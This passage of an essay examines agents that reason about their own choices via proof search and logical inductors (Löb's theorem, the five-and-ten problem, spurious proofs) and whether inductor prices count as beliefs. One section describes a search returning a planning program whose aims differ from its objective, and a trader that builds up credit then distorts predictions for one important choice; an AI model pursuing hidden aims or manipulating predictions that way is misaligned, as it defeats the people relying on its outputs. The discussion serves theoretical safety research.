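The proof-search selector becomes this program if it records theorems about what follows from its own output instead of theorems of the form "the value of Xᵢ is at least q". The enumeration, the proof checking and the rule of returning the option with the largest number all stay the same.

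In simple cases, even this change is unnecessary. We could write one formula for each action by replacing every call to agent() in the text of world() with a fixed number, give the formulas to an ordinary selector, and take the action whose formula it chooses. But this works only if we can find every place where the world depends on the choice. Suppose the predictor uses agent2(), a differently written program that always gives the same output as agent(). If we replace only the visible call, the closed box appears to contain a fixed amount x. Taking both boxes then appears to pay x + 1,000 and taking one appears to pay x, so the selector chooses both and the player gets 1,000. Slepnev's program can prove that agent2() and agent() give the same output, so it still gets 1,000,000.

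With this flexibility, the options no longer have well-defined values. On a selector's usual list, D is worth 1 whether or not the selector returns it. But world() takes no input and has exactly one output, so there is no fact in arithmetic about what it would have returned if agent() had returned something else. *Controlling Constant Programs*, a 2010 post that builds on Slepnev's model, describes such an agent as controlling a program whose output is already determined.

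In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Since agent() returns 1, the statement "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns 50 million" is true. The program would go wrong if it could prove this, but Slepnev argues that it can't. Proofs of two different payoffs for action 2 would together imply that agent() does not return 2, which would make every payoff for that action provable in arithmetic, however large. The program would then return 2, and arithmetic would have proved something false. This argument requires a search long enough to reach those larger payoffs, though, and someone has to choose Slepnev's length limit.

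### Löb's theorem and proofs about one's own choice

An ordinary selector has a similar problem when a formula on its list describes the selector itself. The list from earlier sections contains H, worth 1/2, and S, worth 1 if the selector returns H and 0 otherwise. If the search found a proof that S is 1, the selector would return S, and S would be 0. A sound theory proves nothing false, so the selector never finds such a proof in time. It therefore returns H, and S is worth 1. The record of the finished run gives a proof of this, but only a longer search could reach it. Giving the selector more time doesn't help, because S then describes the selector with its new deadline. The certified bound on S stays at 0, even though S is computable.

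Now let T be "1 if this selector returns T, and 0 otherwise", and put T first on a list with A, which is worth 0.6. Either answer would be consistent, since T is worth more than A if the selector returns T and less if it doesn't. We need Löb's theorem, proved in 1955, to find out which answer the selector gives. By this theorem, whenever Peano arithmetic proves "if P has a proof, then P is true", it also proves P. This is surprising because the quoted statement looks like a harmless assumption that proofs can be trusted. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows as a special case. If Peano arithmetic proved that 0 = 1 has no proof, it would prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", and hence 0 = 1.

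Let P be the sentence "the selector returns T". If the search finds a proof of P, T gets a certified bound of 1. No formula can do better, and T wins ties because it comes first, so the selector returns T and P is true. This reasoning can be formalized in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem arithmetic proves P. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that, with a long enough deadline, the selector finds the proof and returns T. The circularity is harmless here because T is the better formula.

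In the *five-and-ten problem* the circularity is harmful. An agent has to take either 5 or 10 dollars, and the world program U returns the amount it takes. The agent in *Embedded Agency* searches for a proof of any sentence of the form "if I take 5, U returns x, and if I take 10, U returns y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

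One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the 10. But let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, U is 5, and if the agent takes 10, U is 0". Then:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, and because 5 is larger than 0, it takes the 5.
2. U is therefore 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is true as well.
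4. Arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves "if P has a proof, then P is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves P.

If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5. It has made no logical mistake, and every statement it has proved is true. The proof is *spurious* in the sense that the 10 looks worthless only because the agent won't take it. A longer search does not help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

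In this simple world, an agent that looks at short proofs first and accepts the first one comparing the two actions soon learns the true payoffs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows how such an agent can find a spurious proof first instead. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a family of proposals that evaluate a choice by what follows logically from the agent's program making it.) If we add a long calculation to the part of the world program that pays out the 10, the proof of the true payoffs gets longer because it must include the calculation. The spurious proof doesn't need that part of the program, so it stays about as short as before.

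The same post considers an agent that receives its proofs from a separate program and checks each one. The supplier searches for a proof that the worse action is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. The proof is valid, so the agent accepts it and takes the worse action. An ordinary selector is much safer with an untrustworthy supplier, because when the values on the list are fixed, the worst the supplier can do is withhold proofs.

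*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) traces the problem to the agent's knowledge of its own search order. Arithmetic has to prove that the agent will find a certain proof, not merely that the proof exists, and this requires knowing the order. In the paper's model, the agent considers possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and stores the first one it can prove. Suppose it tries 5 first for taking the 5, and 0 first for taking the 10. If arithmetic proved that the agent doesn't take the 10, the agent would store a payoff of 0 for the 10 and take the 5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic does prove that the agent doesn't take the 10, so the agent takes the 5.

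Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair known as *playing chicken with the universe*. The agent first checks whether arithmetic proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) uses this rule to exclude false payoffs in Newcomb's problem. Suppose arithmetic proved "if the agent takes one box, it gets 42". Arithmetic also proves that the agent gets 1,000,000 if it takes one box, so together these would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The rule would then make the agent take one box, and arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. If arithmetic is sound, this never happens, and the agent finds only the intended payoffs.

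Benson-Tilsen proves that, in his model, the only search order sure to find the best action is one that tries the highest conceivable payoff first for every action. This has the same effect as playing chicken. But the agent in these proofs has an oracle that reveals whether any given sentence has a proof, and no computer can implement such an oracle. Benson-Tilsen also finds it unsatisfactory that the agent protects itself by deliberately undermining its self-knowledge, and doubts whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own program.

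Others have tried to distinguish honest proofs from spurious ones. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) suggests drawing valid proofs at random, with short ones more likely, and taking the probability of a payoff given an action to be the share of proofs that lead from that action to that payoff. Honest proofs should then dominate, because spurious ones usually have to simulate the agent first, which makes them longer. This proposal has trouble with the example involving the long calculation, where the spurious proof may be the shorter one. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* treats the problem as one of reasoning from logically impossible premises, and tries causal graphs instead of proof search.

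### Conditioning on one's own action

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the problem. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagines a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that action 1 would yield 1 and that action 2 would yield 5, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. Both beliefs are true when read as "if … then" statements in logic, so scoring the agent on the accuracy of its beliefs would not reveal anything wrong.

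An agent based on a logical inductor could compare the expected payoffs conditional on each action. If A is the sentence that the agent takes a certain action and B is a sentence about the payoff, the probability of B conditional on A is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of A. If the agent is certain that it will not take the action, both prices are 0 and the ratio is undefined. A logical inductor's prices on a given day may be slightly above 0, but then a small error in either price can produce a large error in the ratio.

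For example, let the agent take 5 or 10, and let U be the amount divided by 10, so that taking the 10 makes U equal to 1. Suppose the price of "the agent takes 10" is 0.001. The price of "the agent takes 10 and U is 1" ought to be 0.001 as well, which gives a conditional expectation of 1. If it is only 0.0001, and the price of "the agent takes 10 and U is 0" is the remaining 0.0009, the conditional expectation drops to 0.1. The agent expects 0.5 from taking the 5, so a pricing error of 0.0009 leads it to take the 5. The logical induction criterion makes such errors shrink over time, but not necessarily faster than the price of the action.

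*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that some logical inductors would lead this agent to take the 5 in the limit. In the construction, one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that U will be about 0.5 if the agent takes the 5 and about 0 if the agent takes the 10. Each bet counts only if its condition comes true. The agent takes the 5, so the first bet is accurate and the second is void. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in every later round, and no other trader has enough money to correct the prices.

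Sam Eisenstat pointed out in a comment that this example has a solution. If the inductor's prices obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" exactly on every day, and proved sentences get a price of exactly 1, then the prices have to agree with the proof that taking the 10 makes U equal to 1. But this solution requires such a proof, and an agent would use an inductor mainly for problems in which it can't prove what its actions lead to.

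Another remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes any action whose price falls below a small threshold ε. Bets about that action then sometimes count, so a dishonest trader loses money. With this rule, Garrabrant's agent takes the 10 in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds. Exploration may be harmful for an agent that makes many decisions, because it will occasionally take a disastrous action just to test it.

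Exploration can also teach the wrong lesson. Garrabrant changes the payoff to

U = (amount taken + 100 × the price of "the agent takes 5")/1000

An agent that reliably takes the 5 has a price near 1 and receives about 105/1000 = 0.105. An agent that reliably takes the 10 has a price near 0 and receives about 0.01. But taking the 10 adds 0.005 whatever the price, and the market can't predict which rounds are explorations. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 and misses the larger reward. This is a version of Newcomb's problem. Slepnev's program did well on that problem because it treated the prediction and the choice as outputs of one program.

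*My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a later and explicitly tentative post, nonetheless defends conditional expectations. It argues that a bookmaker can take money from any agent whose estimates of what an action would lead to differ from its expectations conditional on that action. The post also notes that agents that use conditional expectations still behave foolishly in some problems involving Löb's theorem.

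A selector that uses an inductor avoids this problem as long as its formulas don't mention its choice. It compares ordinary expectations. Its inductor also gets feedback even on the formulas it rejects, whereas an agent never learns what a rejected action would have led to.

### When the best formula describes an agent

Even an ordinary selector can return a program that acts. Suppose each formula gives the score that one program would earn by running a simulated factory. Choosing the formula with the largest value then means choosing a program, and the best program may well be one that plans. *Embedded Agency* warns that a search over any space rich enough to contain agents may find one whose aims differ from the search's objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) studies this possibility in machine learning, where training for a high score may produce a model that is itself an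 optimizer with a different objective.

Proofs give limited protection here, because a certified lower bound would guarantee only that the program does well in the simulated factory. A program that would behave differently in a real factory could have the same bound.

The obvious reply is that the selector has only returned text. Somebody put agents on the list, and somebody would have to run the chosen program. A brute-force search would return the same program as the most sophisticated selector, so the danger comes from what is on the list and what people do with the answer. However much computing power it had, a selector could not return an agent from the four-formula list, because that list contains only a fixed number and some digits. This reply seems right about the selector, but using the program it returns could still be dangerous.

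### Traders with ends of their own

A logical inductor rewards traders only for profitable bets, but Abram Demski argues that this doesn't rule out agents. Feedback about what is true or false favours hypotheses that predict well, and a hypothesis that pursues some further goal can predict as well as any other. A rich enough class of hypotheses will contain some that use their predictions as actions.

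Such a trader could influence the choice wherever more than one prediction would come true if the market made it. Suppose a selector uses an inductor to choose between formula A and formula T, which is worth 1 if the selector returns it and 0 otherwise. The selector returns T if the market predicts a value close to 1 for T, and returns A if the market predicts a value close to 0. Either prediction would be accurate, so a rich trader can determine which one comes true without losing money. Garrabrant's trader does something similar when it keeps the agent from taking the 10.

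The best defence of the inductor is that most formulas leave no such freedom. The value of D does not depend on what the market expects, so a trader that pushes its price in the wrong direction loses money once the proof arrives, and can keep doing this only until its earlier profits run out. But this defence works only over the long run. A trader could build up money through years of accurate bets and then spend it all on distorting the estimates for one important choice.

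A designer could also restrict the traders to a class too simple to contain agents. The inductor would then lose its guarantee against all efficiently computable traders, and with it many of the results about learning patterns. For formulas like T, it might be better to add an explicit rule for choosing among the predictions that would come true. This rule wouldn't reduce accuracy, since all of these predictions are accurate. But it would have to rank some outcomes above others, such as a selector getting 1 from T above one getting 0.6 from A, so the inductor would no longer choose predictions for accuracy alone.

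## Does such a program have beliefs?

Papers on logical induction describe an inductor's prices as beliefs, and it is just as natural to say that a proof-search selector believes the bounds it has proved. Whether either program literally has beliefs depends on what a belief is, which philosophers dispute. On most of the main accounts, the case for having beliefs is stronger for the logical inductor than for the selector, because the inductor has degrees of confidence in sentences that nobody has proved.

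### Four accounts of belief

One tradition defines belief by betting. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the philosopher Frank Ramsey described the degree of a belief, roughly, as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Someone who will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains believes to degree 0.7 that it will rain. The statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell such a ticket.

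In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript to the essay, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of subjective probability and instead read it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On this later view, degrees of belief belong to a theory of how someone acts, and it makes little sense to ascribe them to something that does not act.

The representational account, which Jerry Fodor defended, holds that believing it is raining is having an internal state that means "it is raining" and plays the right part in reasoning and action. The state has to combine with other beliefs to produce new ones, and with desires to produce behaviour. Because their desires differ, one person with this belief may take an umbrella and another may dance in the puddles.

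The tracking account starts from a state's function. A fuel gauge can be wrong because its function is to show how much petrol is in the tank, and a stuck gauge still has that function even though it fails to perform it. Fred Dretske argued in 1988 that an internal indicator becomes a belief when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates.

Daniel Dennett held that anything has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. He called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. For example, tracing a chess computer's circuits is usually a hopeless way to predict its next move, but we can easily assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and will do what is sensible.

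These accounts may attribute beliefs to too many things. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, claimed in 1979 that even a thermostat has beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. He admitted that we can understand a thermostat without talking of beliefs, but thought that a general theory should include the simplest cases, much as arithmetic includes 0 and 1. John Searle gave the standard objection a year later, that a theory of mind should explain how people differ from thermostats, so a theory on which both have beliefs fails as a theory of mind. Dennett replied that there is no sharp line between the two. A thermostat is at the bottom of a scale, and a system moves up as its states become richer and more varied in their effects.

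### The selector's stored bounds

On the four-formula list, a proof-search selector might have stored certified lower bounds of 0.6 for A and 1/9 for D.

The betting account of belief can be applied to the selector because its choices show what bets it would make. Let R be "1 if the digit in B is a 7, 0 otherwise" and let R′ be "1 if the digit in B is not a 7, 0 otherwise". Until the selector computes the digit, both have a bound of 0, so it would choose a formula worth 0.01 over either of them. If choices reveal degrees of belief, it gives less than 0.01 to the digit's being a 7 and less than 0.01 to its not being a 7. A consistent bettor's degrees of belief in these two possibilities would add up to 1, but the selector's add up to less than 0.02. Once the selector has proved that R′ is 1, it chooses R′ over any formula with a bound below 1. On the betting account, it therefore fully believes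 the bounds it has proved but has no sensible degree of belief in anything else.

**Representation.** The stored 1/9 stands for the fact that D is worth at least 1/9, and it affects which formula the selector returns. On a generous reading of the representational account, that is enough for a belief. But the bound affects nothing else, because the basic search tries the same next string of symbols whatever bounds it has stored, and the selector never reasons from one bound to another. The thermostat's reading has a similarly narrow role, so if Fodor's conditions exclude the thermostat, they exclude the selector too.

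The designer gave each bound the function of staying at or below the formula's value. A bound can fail to do this if a memory fault changes a digit or the axioms are inconsistent, so it can be wrong in the way a gauge can. However, the selector would not meet Dretske's condition, because a programmer made the bounds control its choice, and its past successes and failures do not change that arrangement.

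**The intentional stance.** Attributing beliefs to the selector is no more useful than attributing them to the thermostat. "It returns whichever formula it believes to be largest" predicts the selector's choice, but so does "it returns the formula with the largest certified bound", which is just as short and more exact. The language of belief would also mislead, because we would expect a sensible believer who wanted a high value to consider the averages and perhaps prefer C to A. The selector never does this without a proof.

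### The inductor's prices

The logical inductor fits the betting account almost by definition. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* treats a price both as a degree of confidence and as a stance on which bets are desirable. If the price of R, "the digit in B is a 7", is 0.1, the inductor will buy or sell a share in R for 0.1, as de Finetti required.

It is hard to say whether the inductor's bets express beliefs, because it doesn't care whether it wins them. Ramsey's bettors want the prize, but the market's money is only a number that the program keeps track of. The inductor does meet de Finetti's definition, which mentions only the price at which someone will trade. But anyone who thinks that a bet expresses belief only when the bettor cares about winning will deny that the inductor's offers express belief.

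Prices of 0 raise a more technical problem. On each day, Garrabrant and colleagues' inductor gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences. All the rest have a price of 0, including sentences that no trader has yet mentioned. If we read every price as a degree of belief, the inductor is certain that such a sentence is false and equally certain that its negation is false. It makes more sense to say that the inductor has no belief about a sentence until some trader can trade it. Similarly, the selector's bound of 0 may just mean that the program has found nothing yet.

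On the representational account, the main doubt is whether the prices are about anything. Suppose we number the basic sentences of arithmetic and connect the inductor to a program that proves theorems. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the inductor then receives only messages such as "#92305 or #19666 is true" and "#8517 is false". The traders don't need to use the sentences' meanings either. If "φ" is priced below "not not φ", a trader can profit by buying the first and selling the second, whatever φ means.

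The best reply is that a sentence of arithmetic gets much of its meaning from its logical connections with other sentences, and the prices come to fit these connections. It is much easier to identify a number from the many true equations it appears in than to identify a cat or a thunderstorm from the true sentences about it. The prices also do more than the selector's bounds, because they influence the traders' orders, and the results of those orders affect later prices of other sentences. This is closer to a person's reasoning than what a thermostat does, though still not much like it.

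The tracking account suits the inductor better than the selector. A trader that has bet correctly has more money and so more influence on the price, while one that has lost its budget no longer affects it. The indicators that control the prices therefore do so partly because they have been right before, which comes close to Dretske's condition.

It is less clear which fact the prices track. Provability induction covers efficiently computable lists of programs that all halt, or that all provably never halt, so the inductor learns to predict both. But if a program never halts and the axioms can't prove that it never halts, the price of "this program halts" settles above 0, as it does for any undecidable sentence. For such a program, Garrabrant and colleagues show only that the price on day n of "this program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 for any computable function f.

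The prices thus follow what the axioms can establish, and don't reach certainty about truths that the axioms leave open. This doesn't mean that the inductor has beliefs only about provability, since a detective without conclusive evidence still has beliefs about the murderer and not just about the evidence.

On Dennett's view, the inductor is an excellent candidate for having beliefs. Nobody could follow its search for prices step by step, but we can predict that it will come to price a claim about the value of a digit of π at about 0.1 if it has no better method, or price a theorem near 1 once it has learned the pattern. Many of the theorems about logical inductors are predictions that the inductor's price will eventually match what a good reasoner would think. These predictions are weaker than those we can make about a chess computer, because the intentional stance lets us predict the computer's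 next move, while the theorems give no date by which the inductor's price will match.

### Knowing its own prices

Some philosophers set stricter conditions for having beliefs. Donald Davidson held that nothing can have beliefs without having the concept of belief, because a believer must understand that it could be mistaken. The logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed that someone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that every good reasoner must meet Hintikka's condition, since people seem to have implicit knowledge. They show, however, that a logical inductor meets a version of it.

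The inductor is a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices. One such sentence is "on day n, the price of φₙ is between a and b", where φ₁, φ₂, … is a sequence that some program can write down efficiently. The *introspection* theorem gives a margin that shrinks to 0 as n grows. If the price of φₙ is inside the interval by more than the margin, the inductor gives the sentence about its price a probability close to 1 on the same day, and if the price is outside by more than the margin, it gives that sentence a probability close to 0. The theorem doesn't cover prices within the margin of a or b.

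For example, suppose that φₙ is a sentence about a distant digit of π and that its price on day n is 0.1. For large n, the sentence "today's price of φₙ is between 0.05 and 0.15" then has a price near 1. Traders can respond to the day's prices, with limited precision, and the deductive process later outputs a proof of what those prices were. If the true sentence about the price had a low price itself, a trader could buy it and profit once it was proved.

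The inductor's expectation of its own current price also comes to agree with that price, and its expectation of a variable comes to agree with its expectation of that expectation. As with provability induction, these results apply to patterns that the inductor has had time to learn, so on any given day it may be wrong about its own price for a particular sentence.

A proof-search selector has much less access to itself. It could prove what its bounds were at an earlier step, because the record of a finite computation is a proof of its result. But the basic algorithm doesn't look for such proofs, and they would not affect its choice unless a formula on the list described the selector.

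### A sentence about its own price

Self-knowledge invites paradox. The ancient liar sentence, "this sentence is false", is false if it is true and true if it is false. A similar sentence can refer to a logical inductor's own prices. For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence

"the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8".

A standard technique from Gödel's work lets arithmetic express this. Whatever price the market chooses, it will look wrong once we know what the price was:

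| Price of χₙ on day n | χₙ is | Profitable trade | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | true | buy | 0.30 |
| 0.79 | true | buy | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | false | sell | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | false | sell | 0.90 |

A trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, so no trader can exploit this by switching abruptly from buying to selling at 0.8. One trader might buy a full share at 0.795, half a share at 0.7975, nothing at 0.8, and sell a full share at 0.805. Its orders at 0.7999999 and 0.8000001 are nearly identical, even though χₙ is true at the first price and false at the second.

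Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n tends to 0.8. The price gets so close to 0.8 that no efficient method can exploit the difference. The proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often.

The proportion of true sentences is stable at 80% because buyers then break even on average. At a price of about 0.8, a buyer gains 0.2 per share when χₙ is true and loses 0.8 when it is false, so the average result is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If 90% were true, the buyer would gain 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.1 per share on average, and traders would push the price up. But a higher price makes χₙ false, so the proportion of true sentences would fall.

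This uncertainty is consistent with the introspection theorem. For large n, the inductor is nearly certain that its price for χₙ is between 0.79 and 0.81. It is uncertain only about which side of 0.8 the price is on, and the theorem guarantees nothing at such a boundary. Afterwards, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the exact price and find out whether χₙ was true.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a case where a friend with a very precise brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, you have reason to doubt it, and if you become confident that it is false, you have reason to believe it. The reasonable response is to hover around 80%, unsure what the scanner will show.

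*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* contrasts its method with logics that add symbols for "knows" and "believes". The inductor instead expresses its beliefs about itself in ordinary arithmetic, and it avoids the paradoxes of self-reference because its beliefs come in degrees. A believer that had to accept or reject every sentence could not avoid them this way. A proof-search selector avoids them by giving no answer. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, for example, the selector will never prove Gödel's sentence "this sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic".

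### Trusting its later prices

People usually expect to know more about a problem after thinking about it for another week. Similarly, a logical inductor comes to set its prices as if its later prices will be more accurate.

A logical inductor learns not to expect its opinion to move in a particular direction. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.2 to the price of φ rising to 0.9 by some later day, and 0.8 to its falling to 0.15. The expected later price is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3. By a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, today's price should also be about 0.3. If it were 0.5, the inductor would in effect be giving φ a higher probability now than it expects to give it later.

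The *self-trust* theorem is stronger. Roughly, it states that

today's probability of φ, given that the later price of φ is above p, is at least about p.

In the example, φ now looks unlikely, but its probability today, given that its price will rise to 0.9, should be about 0.9. The inductor treats its own later confidence as good evidence, but it would not treat a poor reasoner's later confidence that way.

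Paradoxical sentences are a sensible exception. Let φ be "the price of this sentence on day 1,000 will be below 0.5". If the later price is exactly 0.5, φ is false, so its probability given that price should be near 0 rather than 0.5. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually as the later price rises past p. Given only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor gives φ a probability of about 0.5.

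Proof search can't achieve full self-trust. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory can't prove, for every sentence, that the sentence is true if the theory proves it. The inductor avoids this limit because it only has to assign a high probability to its later prices being accurate, and because it gives up precision where a paradox would arise.

These results strengthen the case for calling the prices beliefs. The inductor estimates both the facts and the reliability of its own estimates, which is close to what Davidson required. But a sceptic can reply that the inductor learns about its own prices by the same method as it learns about any other program's output. Nothing in the theorems requires it to have a notion of "I" or of being mistaken.

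### When the prices contradict one another

On any given day, the market's prices may be inconsistent. Suppose φ costs 0.4 and "not φ" costs 0.3. A trader can buy both for 0.7 and is certain to receive 1. It is also unclear how strongly the inductor believes φ. The price of φ suggests 0.4, but the price of "not φ" suggests 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If beliefs have to obey the laws of probability, as de Finetti argued, these prices can't be beliefs.

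By that standard, though, people have no beliefs either. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) begins with a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than she could win. She plainly has beliefs about the bet before she computes it. She may think that the stakes are fair and that every digit is equally likely, although one of the ten possibilities is a theorem and the other nine contradict the axioms of arithmetic.

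Hacking proposed that a logical connection should constrain people's probabilities only once they have established it. By that standard, many of the inductor's inconsistencies are excusable. Before the inductor has learned that two claims about a long computation exclude each other, it may assign both a probability of 0.9, and a person who had not noticed the connection might do the same. Garrabrant and colleagues find Hacking's methods unsatisfactory but describe their own approach as similar in spirit. In the limit, the inductor's probabilities become fully coherent.

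Lack of time is a weaker excuse for inconsistent prices on φ and "not φ", since seeing that they conflict takes no calculation. A person who bet on both at odds that guaranteed a loss would seem confused rather than short of time. The excuse fails altogether for the logical inductor described earlier whose prices are all 0 on day 23, since on that day it offers to sell "1 + 1 = 2" for nothing. So meeting the criterion does not by itself show that a program has beliefs on a particular day. Its prices that day must also be reasonably consistent, at least where the connections between sentences are obvious.

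### When somebody else does the acting

An inductor only outputs prices. Given the same prices, one user could choose the formula with the highest expectation and another the formula with the lowest. The user's rule for choosing therefore seems to supply all the behaviour that the betting and representational accounts require. On Ramsey's later view, the degrees of belief would belong to the inductor and user together.

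Part of this objection would also imply that people have no beliefs, because beliefs never determine behaviour without some aim. Two people who both believe that a bridge is unsafe may do opposite things if one is a pedestrian and the other a saboteur. So the fact that the prices don't determine behaviour on their own doesn't show that they aren't beliefs. A weather forecaster also has beliefs about rain even if other people make all the decisions about umbrellas.

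But the forecaster has aims of her own and would take an umbrella herself, whereas the inductor's prices guide only the simulated trades and its later prices. The case for belief is therefore stronger for a complete selector that uses the inductor to choose formulas than for the inductor alone. However, the rule for choosing adds only a few lines of code, and it would be odd if those turned a table of numbers into a set of beliefs. On the tracking account, the inductor would already have beliefs without that rule, as long as guiding the simulated trades counts as behaviour.

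### "Belief" as a label

It is also possible that "belief" is only a convenient name in the 2016 paper. Garrabrant and colleagues say they will interpret the numbers as prices, probabilities or truth values, depending on the context. They then say they will "often speak as if" the prices represent a reasoner's beliefs, and justify this by the fact that the prices are coherent in the limit.

The formal definition of a *belief state* is very broad. It covers any computable assignment of fractions between 0 and 1 to sentences, as long as all but finitely many sentences get 0. For example, a table that gives 0.37 to "1 + 1 = 2" and 0 to everything else is a belief state, although nobody would say that the table believes anything.

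They also ask us to picture the reasoner as a person who fills in one column of a large spreadsheet each day, perhaps with a computer's help. Here the beliefs belong to the person, and the spreadsheet records them. When an algorithm fills in every column, no person holds the beliefs, and we can't tell from the picture whether the algorithm holds them instead.

The theorems would still hold if the paper used "price" throughout, so they can't depend on the word "belief". But calling the numbers prices doesn't show that they aren't beliefs. The table with 0.37 in it and a logical inductor both fit the definition, but only the inductor updates its numbers in response to proofs, predicts theorems before they are proved, and comes to estimate its own numbers accurately.

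## Does it update as Bayes' rule requires?

A logical inductor doesn't compute each day's prices by applying Bayes' rule to the previous day's, and a program that strictly followed the rule could never learn a theorem. The rule does hold in another sense, because conditioning all of an inductor's prices on a sentence produces another inductor. A proof-search selector does only part of a Bayesian update, since it rules out possibilities but doesn't assign weights to those that remain.

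### Conditioning on a theorem

Bayesian *conditioning* is a rule for changing one's mind. Someone who learns that B is true, and learns nothing else, should replace her probability for each sentence A with her old probability for A given B:

new Pr(A) = old Pr(A given B) = Pr(A and B)/Pr(B)

If a fair die lands on an even number, for example, the probability of a six rises from 1/6 to (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3.

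Now let B be a theorem T. A coherent reasoner already gives T probability 1, so "A and not T" has probability 0 and "A and T" has the same probability as A. Therefore Pr(A | T) = Pr(A and T) / Pr(T) = Pr(A). Conditioning on a theorem doesn't change the reasoner's probabilities, even if the theorem would surprise a person.

Treating a finished calculation as an ordinary observation does not explain how the reasoner learns a digit, because every claim about the digit already had probability 0 or 1. Suppose she sees a computer print "9" and conditions on that event. If she knows the program and trusts the machine, she was already certain that it would print "9". If she doubts the machine, she learns something about its reliability from the printout, but nothing about the digit.

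### Good's evolving probability

The statistician I. J. Good called probabilities that change through thought alone "evolving" and later "dynamic" probabilities. In chess, for example, the rules and the position settle whether White can force a win, so a player who looks six moves ahead learns nothing new about the board. She can still reasonably raise her probability of a forced win from 0.5 to 0.9 when she finds a strong combination.

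A reasoner with limited time can't be fully coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Good with proposing a weaker form of coherence for such reasoners in 1950. An inductor's prices are evolving probabilities in Good's sense, and the logical induction criterion also constrains how they can evolve in the long run.

In science, reasoning sometimes seems to support a theory without any new observations. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein showed that general relativity gives the observed shift, physicists counted this as strong support for his theory. A coherent Bayesian could not have done so then, because she would already have been certain of the shift and, since it is a matter of mathematics, of what the theory implied. Philosophers call this the *problem of old evidence*.

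Garrabrant and colleagues claim only a weak solution. An inductor gets better over time at recognising patterns in data it already has, but it finds its "theories" by going through every efficient trading program in turn. A trader that joins their algorithm late also gets no money for bets it would have won earlier, so it doesn't get the boost that Einstein's theory got.

### From one day's prices to the next

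Suppose that on day 50 an inductor prices "φ and ψ" at 0.3 and ψ at 0.5. The price of φ conditional on ψ is then 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Before day 51, the deductive process outputs ψ. If the inductor updated by conditioning, the price of φ on day 51 would be 0.6. It may instead be 0.7, because a trader has meanwhile finished a calculation that favours φ and started buying it.

The new price can differ from the old conditional price without any error, because the old price could reflect the proof of ψ but not the further day of computation. Prices can also change on a day when the deductive process outputs nothing relevant.

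A conditional price is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, and early on this ratio can exceed 1. If an inductor has not yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences, it might price "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01, which would make φ 1,200% likely given ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap conditional prices at 1. They also set them to 1 when ψ has a price of 0, because the ratio is then undefined.

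### Conditioning the whole market

Despite these oddities, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence ψ yields a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. Both facts are easier to see in an example with several days of prices, where the deductive process has not published ψ.

| Day | Price of ψ | Price of "φ and ψ" | Price of φ given ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
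| 50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 51 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 52 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

By the theorem, the conditional prices in the last column, together with those in the matching column for every other sentence, form a new market that satisfies the logical induction criterion for the enlarged theory. But each conditional price comes from dividing prices within a single row, and no row determines the next. The conditional price rises from 0.60 to 0.75 as the traders continue calculating.

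If ψ is a theorem, its price tends to 1, so the price of φ and the price of φ given ψ tend to the same limit. The two prices may still differ on any given day.

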